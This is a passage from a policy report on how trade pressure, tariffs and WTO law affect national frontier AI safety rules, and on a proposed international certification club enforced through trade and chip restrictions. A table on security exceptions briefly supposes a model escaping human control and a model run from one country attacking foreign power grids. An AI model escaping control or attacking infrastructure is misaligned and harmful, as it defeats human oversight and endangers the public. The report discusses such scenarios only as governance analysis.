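| 16 economies, March 2026 | Excess industrial capacity | No |
| EU, announced July 2026 | Fines on American technology companies | No, and apparently never opened |

Greer's complaint about the Google fine also concerned the Digital Markets Act. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he accused the EU of "de facto forced technology transfer" over two other actions against Google's search engine and its Android phone software. These actions involve AI because the Commission wants rival AI assistants to have the same access to Android phones as Google's own. But they aim to promote competition, and neither requires anyone to test a model for dangerous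 capabilities.

The American case is that the EU singles out American firms. ITIF (2026) points out that five of the seven companies covered by the Digital Markets Act are American, and that these five provide nearly all the services it regulates. The law's penalties also depend on worldwide revenue. The EU answers that the law covers any company with enough power over its market, including ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Šefčovič has offered to discuss digital rules in a new forum but has not offered to abolish them (Corlin, in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*).

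The United States could make a similar argument about frontier AI, since most of the leading developers are American. The argument would be weaker, because the AI Act picks out models by computing power, which has some connection to danger, while the Digital Markets Act picks out companies largely by size. Fewer companies would also back USTR, because most of the big American developers have signed the Code of Practice and would find it awkward to call duties they agreed to follow discriminatory. Meta, which refused to sign, would be the obvious exception.

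Timing may also explain why the United States has not brought a trade case. American threats have often followed a large fine, and the Commission has only been able to fine frontier developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of revenue. For Google's parent company, which had revenue of $403 billion last year, that would be about $12 billion, or roughly twelve times July's fine. The absence of a trade case so far is weak evidence of how the United States would react to a penalty of that size.

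### What smaller countries have promised

Countries with less bargaining power have made more specific promises to the United States. Since October 2025 it has signed "agreements on reciprocal trade" with Malaysia, Cambodia, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan and several others, and it announced a deal with Indonesia in February 2026. These agreements typically give the partner lower or more predictable American tariffs in return for opening its market and changing some of its rules.

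None of the main promises forbids an AI safety law, but some could affect one:

- **Digital rules.** Malaysia promised to avoid measures that "discriminate against U.S. digital services". It could still require every developer to test for biological weapons risks. However, a threshold that mostly caught American models might start an argument about discrimination.
- **Source code.** Malaysia may not make American companies provide source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. The second phrase matters more for frontier AI. Model weights probably aren't source code, but they are easily described as proprietary knowledge, and so are training methods.
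- **Standards.** Indonesia agreed to accept cars built to American safety standards and medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. An American diagnostic device that contains AI could therefore enter Indonesia on the strength of an American review. This is recognition in one direction only, without the years of mutual checking that the EU and the United States needed for medicine factories.
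- **Other agreements.** Malaysia must consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that threatens essential American interests. That could complicate an agreement on AI testing with China, or perhaps even with the EU.

The source code promise is the most likely to limit frontier safety law. If Malaysia wanted to inspect an American model's weights before release, the developer could object that the government was demanding proprietary knowledge in return for market access. A request for query access or a safety report would be less open to that objection, though a detailed report might still reveal protected methods. The promise would matter less in an investigation after release, as long as the company could keep selling whether or not it cooperated.

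These promises are also easier to enforce than most trade law. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken the agreement, it can raise tariffs after consultations, without first winning a case before a neutral panel. The Supreme Court's ruling removed the legal basis for the original tariffs, but Section 301 offers another way to impose them. A small government may therefore avoid rules that could be seen as breaking its promises, especially if few of its officials could make use of a model's weights anyway.

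A trade promise to the United States doesn't necessarily stop a country's frontier AI law from taking effect. In November 2025 South Korea agreed that its laws on digital services, including platform rules, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Its AI Basic Act took effect two months later as planned. In April 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was still asking South Korea, Australia and the EU for "outcomes" on digital rules, according to The Korea Times (2026). The Act may have been less of a priority for US negotiators because its fines are small and its compute threshold is high.

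### Did American pressure cause the Digital Omnibus?

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, three months after the joint statement with the United States. Critics saw it as a concession to Trump and to American technology companies. The *Financial Times* reported that month that Commission officials had discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration, so the suspicion has some basis. But there were at least three European reasons for the delay.

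| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Tariff threats, and reported talks about the Act | The frontier duties, which fall mostly on American developers, kept their dates |
| European industry lobbying | More than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 | The Commission refused at first |
| Late standards | The standards were still well behind schedule when the Commission proposed the delay | They don't explain the other changes in the Omnibus |
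| Worries about competitiveness | Mario Draghi's report for the Commission criticised the burden of EU technology rules in September 2024 | They don't explain why some duties were delayed and others weren't |

Late standards best explain which duties the EU postponed. Companies that make hiring tools needed those standards to know how to comply, while frontier developers already had the Code of Practice. Industry lobbying and fear of falling behind probably explain why the EU was willing to postpone the duties instead of making companies comply without standards. Draghi's report had warned about falling behind before Trump won the election.

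The EU probably did not design the Omnibus mainly to satisfy the United States. The proposal did not change the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, the laws Washington complained about most, and it gave the AI Office more power over developers' own chatbots. Five days after the Commission published it, the US commerce secretary was in Brussels asking for changes to digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs.

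The United States could still have had a smaller influence. American companies also sell high-risk systems, and they lobbied for delay alongside European ones. Tariffs had also made European governments more anxious about their industries, which strengthened the case for cutting costs at home. The EU also had reasons to hide any concession. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* reports that Brussels broadly accepts that regulation isn't helping innovation, but European leaders don't want to be seen giving in to outside pressure on their own laws. On the public evidence, the EU would probably have delayed the high-risk duties without Trump, though perhaps more slowly or for less time.

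### Lighter rules or a harder split?

Pressure works best on a country that depends on the American market and cares little about the rule. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and its digital tax was easy to cancel. France has kept a similar tax since 2019 despite a Section 301 case and repeated tariff threats. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that were planning new digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

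If several smaller countries gave up plans to inspect American models, their rules would become more alike by requiring less of developers. The EU is more likely to resist openly because it has a large market and laws that took years to negotiate. It also has a 2023 law, the "anti-coercion instrument", that lets it respond to economic threats against its policy choices by restricting trade, services or public contracts. The EU does not appear to have used this law against the United States. If it did, the two sides could end up restricting each other's AI companies without either changing a safety rule.

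American pressure could also make it politically harder to fix bad rules. A European government that thought the compute threshold was out of date might hesitate to raise it during a tariff dispute, because voters could see the change as giving in to the United States.

Tariff threats can probably influence enforcement more easily than legislation. A majority in the European Parliament has to vote publicly to repeal a legal obligation, but the AI Office can quietly decide to send a warning instead of proposing a fine. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a €2.95 billion fine on Google because Šefčovič was worried about the trade deal, then imposed it later the same week. The delay hardly mattered in an advertising case, but it would matter more if the Commission were deciding whether to restrict a dangerous model already in use.

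The tariffs at stake are large enough to tempt officials to weaken AI rules. The EU sold roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would cost about €5 billion a year if trade didn't fall. Much of the damage would fall on carmakers and winemakers, who gain little from better-tested language models. To help its frontier AI rules withstand that pressure, a government could let an independent regulator decide on penalties and require it to publish its reasons. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission decides on these penalties, and it also negotiates the EU's trade deals.

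## Could trade restrictions be used to enforce frontier safety rules?

Trade pressure can weaken another country's AI rules, but a group of governments could also use it to strengthen them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan in which member countries would buy AI only from places with adequate safety rules and could refuse to sell chips to the rest. No government appears to have tried this. WTO law might allow a carefully designed version, but the import ban would be hard to enforce because models don't pass through customs.

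### How a certification club would work

Under the plan, an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had put agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still inspect the developers. Civil aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of the agency's standards.

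The plan relies on the following incentives:

1. Members refuse AI products if an uncertified country is part of the supply chain.
2. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries.
3. Developers in those countries lose customers and computing power, so they press their governments to join.
4. Each new member enlarges the club's market, which makes staying out more expensive for everyone else.
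5. In a stronger version, a country must enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would rather let others bear the cost. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left the club, other members might stop enforcing the restrictions too.

The pressure on other countries to join depends heavily on the size of the club's founding group. Suppose a country's developers earn $20 billion a year abroad, and meeting the club's standards would cost $2 billion a year. If members make up 5 per cent of that foreign market, staying out costs $1 billion a year, and the country has no commercial reason to join. At 40 per cent, staying out costs $8 billion. A country whose developers sell mostly at home, as many Chinese ones do, would face much less pressure.

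There is some evidence that this kind of enforcement works. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may accept such penalties mainly where they already agree on the goal, and that agreement may explain part of the treaties' success.

### What inspectors would have to check

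Trager and colleagues suggest that certified countries license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would account for their chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers training frontier models. Regulators would also need a way to confirm that a training run took place on the hardware the developer declared.

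Their example threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do, in one case as low as 10²¹. A club that chose a threshold this low would have to monitor many developers that no frontier law now covers.

The organisation would audit governments partly to protect secrets, since international inspectors inside a laboratory might learn how to build its models. But the organisation would then have to trust each government to police its own leading companies.

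Many governments would struggle to enforce the rules themselves. Trager and colleagues expect that smaller and less developed countries couldn't build or maintain a capable regulator, so the certifying organisation would inspect companies for governments that asked. Each government would still have to impose the penalties. Strict certification would exclude countries that couldn't do so reliably, while a lenient certificate would be weak evidence of safety.

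### Ozone and carbon

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It bans members from trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and members later stopped importing certain products that contained them. An outside country could still trade if the members found that it met the treaty's limits.

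By 2009 every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned chemicals. The trade limits probably helped, but chemical companies had also developed substitutes. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the costs.

The treaty also told members to consider banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics with circuit boards that had been cleaned with CFCs. In 1993, members decided that this wasn't feasible. The AI plan has a similar problem because it would cover goods developed with the help of uncertified AI, and customs officers can't tell by inspecting a car whether such AI helped design its brakes.

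The EU's carbon border charge is a milder precedent. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, fertiliser and some other goods have owed a charge for the emissions from making them. The charge is based on the carbon price that European factories pay, minus any already paid abroad, so other governments have a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the money. Turkey and India have been building carbon markets, though both also had other reasons.

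The charge has drawn objections from rich and poor countries. Russia brought a WTO complaint in 2025. Huang (2026) argues in *Europe Is Embracing Green Protectionism* that rich countries promised to help poorer ones cut emissions but are now penalising them. The lawmakers behind the charge say it complies with WTO rules, but experts quoted in Law360's *EU Must Walk Tightrope With Carbon Tax Under WTO Rules* say that treating all traders equally can be difficult in practice.

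The United States calls the EU's carbon border tax discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026). The US investigation also covers proposals to extend the tax to more goods, Law360 reports.

| | Montreal Protocol | EU carbon charge | Proposed AI club |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders face | A ban on trade in listed chemicals and some products | A charge based on emissions | A ban on their AI products, and perhaps no chips |
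| What officials check | The chemical or product | Emissions data from factories | Where a model was trained, and under what rules |
| Can a careful producer in an outside country still sell? | Yes, if its country meets the limits | Yes, and it pays less | Not under the basic plan |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund and extra time | No dedicated fund | Inspections on request and shared technology |
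| Result | Every UN member joined | Some encouragement for carbon pricing; a WTO complaint and a US investigation | Untested |

### Models don't stop at the border

Officials can turn away or hold an airline's planes, but an AI model doesn't have to pass through a port or airport where they could stop it. To keep out an uncertified developer, a member could order app stores, cloud companies and payment firms not to deal with it. A developer that sells subscriptions would lose most of its lawful business there, although some customers would get around the block.

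The ban would have much less effect on a developer that gives its weights away, because the developer earns nothing directly from downloads and users can pass copies to each other. The ban could still stop banks and hospitals from using the model openly, but people who want to misuse the model would be less likely to obey.

A dangerous model could also harm a member country that had blocked it, if someone abroad used it to make a pathogen. CFCs posed the same problem, since they damage the ozone layer wherever people release them. The Montreal Protocol succeeded because countries stopped making the chemicals. An AI club would likewise have to change what developers in other countries build.

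Chips are easier to control because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Smugglers can still move chips, and a developer that can't buy them may rent them in a foreign data centre. The plan's licensing rules for data centres are meant to prevent that, but would work only where governments enforced them.

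### Sea turtles and Article XX

A ban on AI goods from uncertified countries would probably break two basic GATT rules, the one against import bans and the one requiring equal treatment of goods from all WTO members. The countries imposing the ban would then need an exception. Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, among other aims. Its opening clause forbids governments to apply these measures in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade. GATS, which covers services, has a similar exception that would matter for AI accessed over the internet.

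*US–Shrimp* (1998) is the closest precedent, because it also concerned a ban based on certifying countries. Shrimp nets can drown sea turtles, so the United States refused shrimp from countries it hadn't certified as protecting them. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that the law served a legitimate conservation aim and that a government may sometimes make access to its market depend on another country's policies.

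The United States lost because of how it applied the ban. It:

- required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their local conditions;
- refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used nets that let turtles escape;
- negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained;
- gave some countries three years to adapt and others only four months;
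- offered rejected countries no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

The United States kept the ban but agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The judges held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

The AI plan risks repeating the second mistake. If Canada were uncertified, the Canadian developer in the earlier examples would lose its foreign customers even if its model had passed every test. The club could avoid this by letting such a developer accept direct inspection. The proposed organisation's inspectors could do this, although under the plan they would mainly be available to governments.

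Trager and colleagues think their restrictions would probably meet the necessity test if they were effective, which would be hard to achieve for a model that anyone can download. They also argue that the organisation's standards could count as international standards under the TBT Agreement. After *US–Tuna II*, the organisation would have to be open to all WTO members for this to happen, so standards written by a closed group of allies wouldn't qualify.

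### Can a government simply cite security?

GATT's Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed situations. These include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or in goods that supply a military, and a "war or other emergency in international relations". An AI club would have trouble with this list. The legal appendix by Trager and colleagues quotes the article's broad opening words but doesn't discuss the list.

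A panel first interpreted this exception in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia. It argued that the panel had no power to review a security decision, and the United States supported a similar view. The panel disagreed and held that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency, such as an armed conflict, the danger of one, or a serious crisis between states. If there is an emergency, the government can largely define its own security interests, but it must act in good faith and its measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine plainly met the test.

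The United States was less successful in defending its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. It argued that imports were weakening industries it needed for defence, and that each state must judge its own security. In December 2022, panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey rejected both arguments. They found that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the empty Appellate Body, so it didn't have to comply.

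Catastrophic AI risk doesn't fit this exception well. The exception covers action taken "in time of" an emergency, while a certification club is meant to prevent one. The emergency must also be in relations between states, and a laboratory losing control of a model wouldn't automatically qualify. The table applies the panels' reasoning to four situations. Its answers are judgements, because no panel has considered AI risk.

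| Situation | Is it an emergency in international relations? |
|---|---|
| Many experts warn that a future model could escape human control | Probably not |
| A country refuses to adopt the club's standards | No |
| A model run from one country is attacking foreign power grids, and that country's government won't help to stop it | Probably |
| Two nuclear powers threaten each other over a training run | Yes |

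Druzin and colleagues argue that human rights law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, that duty wouldn't be enough here, because the only obligations Article XXI covers are those under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. A Security Council resolution ordering sanctions would qualify, but the United States, China or Russia could veto it.

### Chip controls as the existing case

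The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later limited sales of the machines that make them. China complained to the WTO in December 2022, arguing among other things that the American controls were illegal export restrictions and treated it worse than other members. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to settle national security questions. The WTO does not appear to have set up a panel since.

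If its chip export controls were challenged at the WTO, the United States would have a better defence than it had for its steel tariffs. Armed forces use advanced chips, and Article XXI of the GATT covers goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly". A group of countries that used chip controls to enforce safety rules could use the same defence against countries whose armies might use the chips. It would be less convincing against a friendly country that had merely failed to pass a safety law.

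A US rule from January 2025 came closest to a chip club. It gave 18 allies nearly free access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other countries, and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. A country's treatment depended on its relations with the United States and on keeping chips from unauthorized users, not on whether it tested models for dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

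In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A government that sells exceptions to its export controls will find it harder to persuade others that the controls are about safety.

### The proposals of late 2026

None of the main proposals from November 2026 appears to provide for trade measures.

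| Proposal | What it would do | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Commit countries to human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | Not specified |
| Dario Amodei's legislation | Require outside testing and let the government block risky training | The US government, over frontier developers |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Have developers agree on limits that they may pass only with adequate safeguards | Not specified |

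The British prime minister's office announced the first in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The G20's members include the United States, China, India and Brazil, so their combined market would be large enough to found a club. But a group that broad would probably agree on a political declaration long before it agreed on sanctions.

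Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the second proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. It contains no trade measures, but it could create demand for them, because American developers that had to wait would want foreign rivals to face the same delay, just as European steelmakers wanted foreign competitors to pay for carbon.

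The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI suggested measuring models by how well they predict text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game. Gaming would be an even bigger problem if a country's access to chips depended on the score.

### Who would pay, and who would stay out

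A club gives its members a commercial reason to find fault with outsiders. If European officials helped decide whether Chinese oversight was good enough, the French developer Mistral would benefit if they said no. Published criteria, written reasons and an independent appeal would make abuse harder, and *US–Shrimp* suggests that a club would need something like them anyway. Trager and colleagues suggest giving countries with advanced AI industries more influence to get them to take part, but this would also let newcomers' main competitors judge them.

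Poorer countries have few frontier developers, so a ban on their AI exports would cost them little at first, but having to enforce such a ban against other countries could cost them more. To earn a certificate in the stronger version, Kenya might have to stop its companies from using free Chinese models and pay for American ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommends helping countries meet international standards so that they gain more access to the technology. The ozone treaty provided money and extra time for this kind of help, and an AI club would probably need to do the same.

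Excluded countries could also retaliate. Wälde (2026) reports in *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* that the United States has threatened action over EU environmental and human rights rules that it says unfairly burden American companies. The United States would probably react more strongly to a ban on American AI. China could restrict the minerals that chipmakers need. It announced broad controls on rare earths in October 2025 and suspended them a month later as part of a truce with the United States.

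Sanctions might also lead to two rival clubs. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that export controls and "technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation and haven't stopped AI from spreading. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, co-led that project and co-wrote the certification plan, so support for common rules doesn't divide neatly between China and the West.

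A club without the United States would have to give up most of the leading closed models, and a club without China would struggle to keep out the best downloadable ones. The ozone treaty had an easier start because the United States and Europe, which made most of the world's CFCs, both joined early. If the United States and China both joined an AI club, its trade restrictions could put real pressure on smaller countries, but the restrictions would do much less to make the United States or China join.
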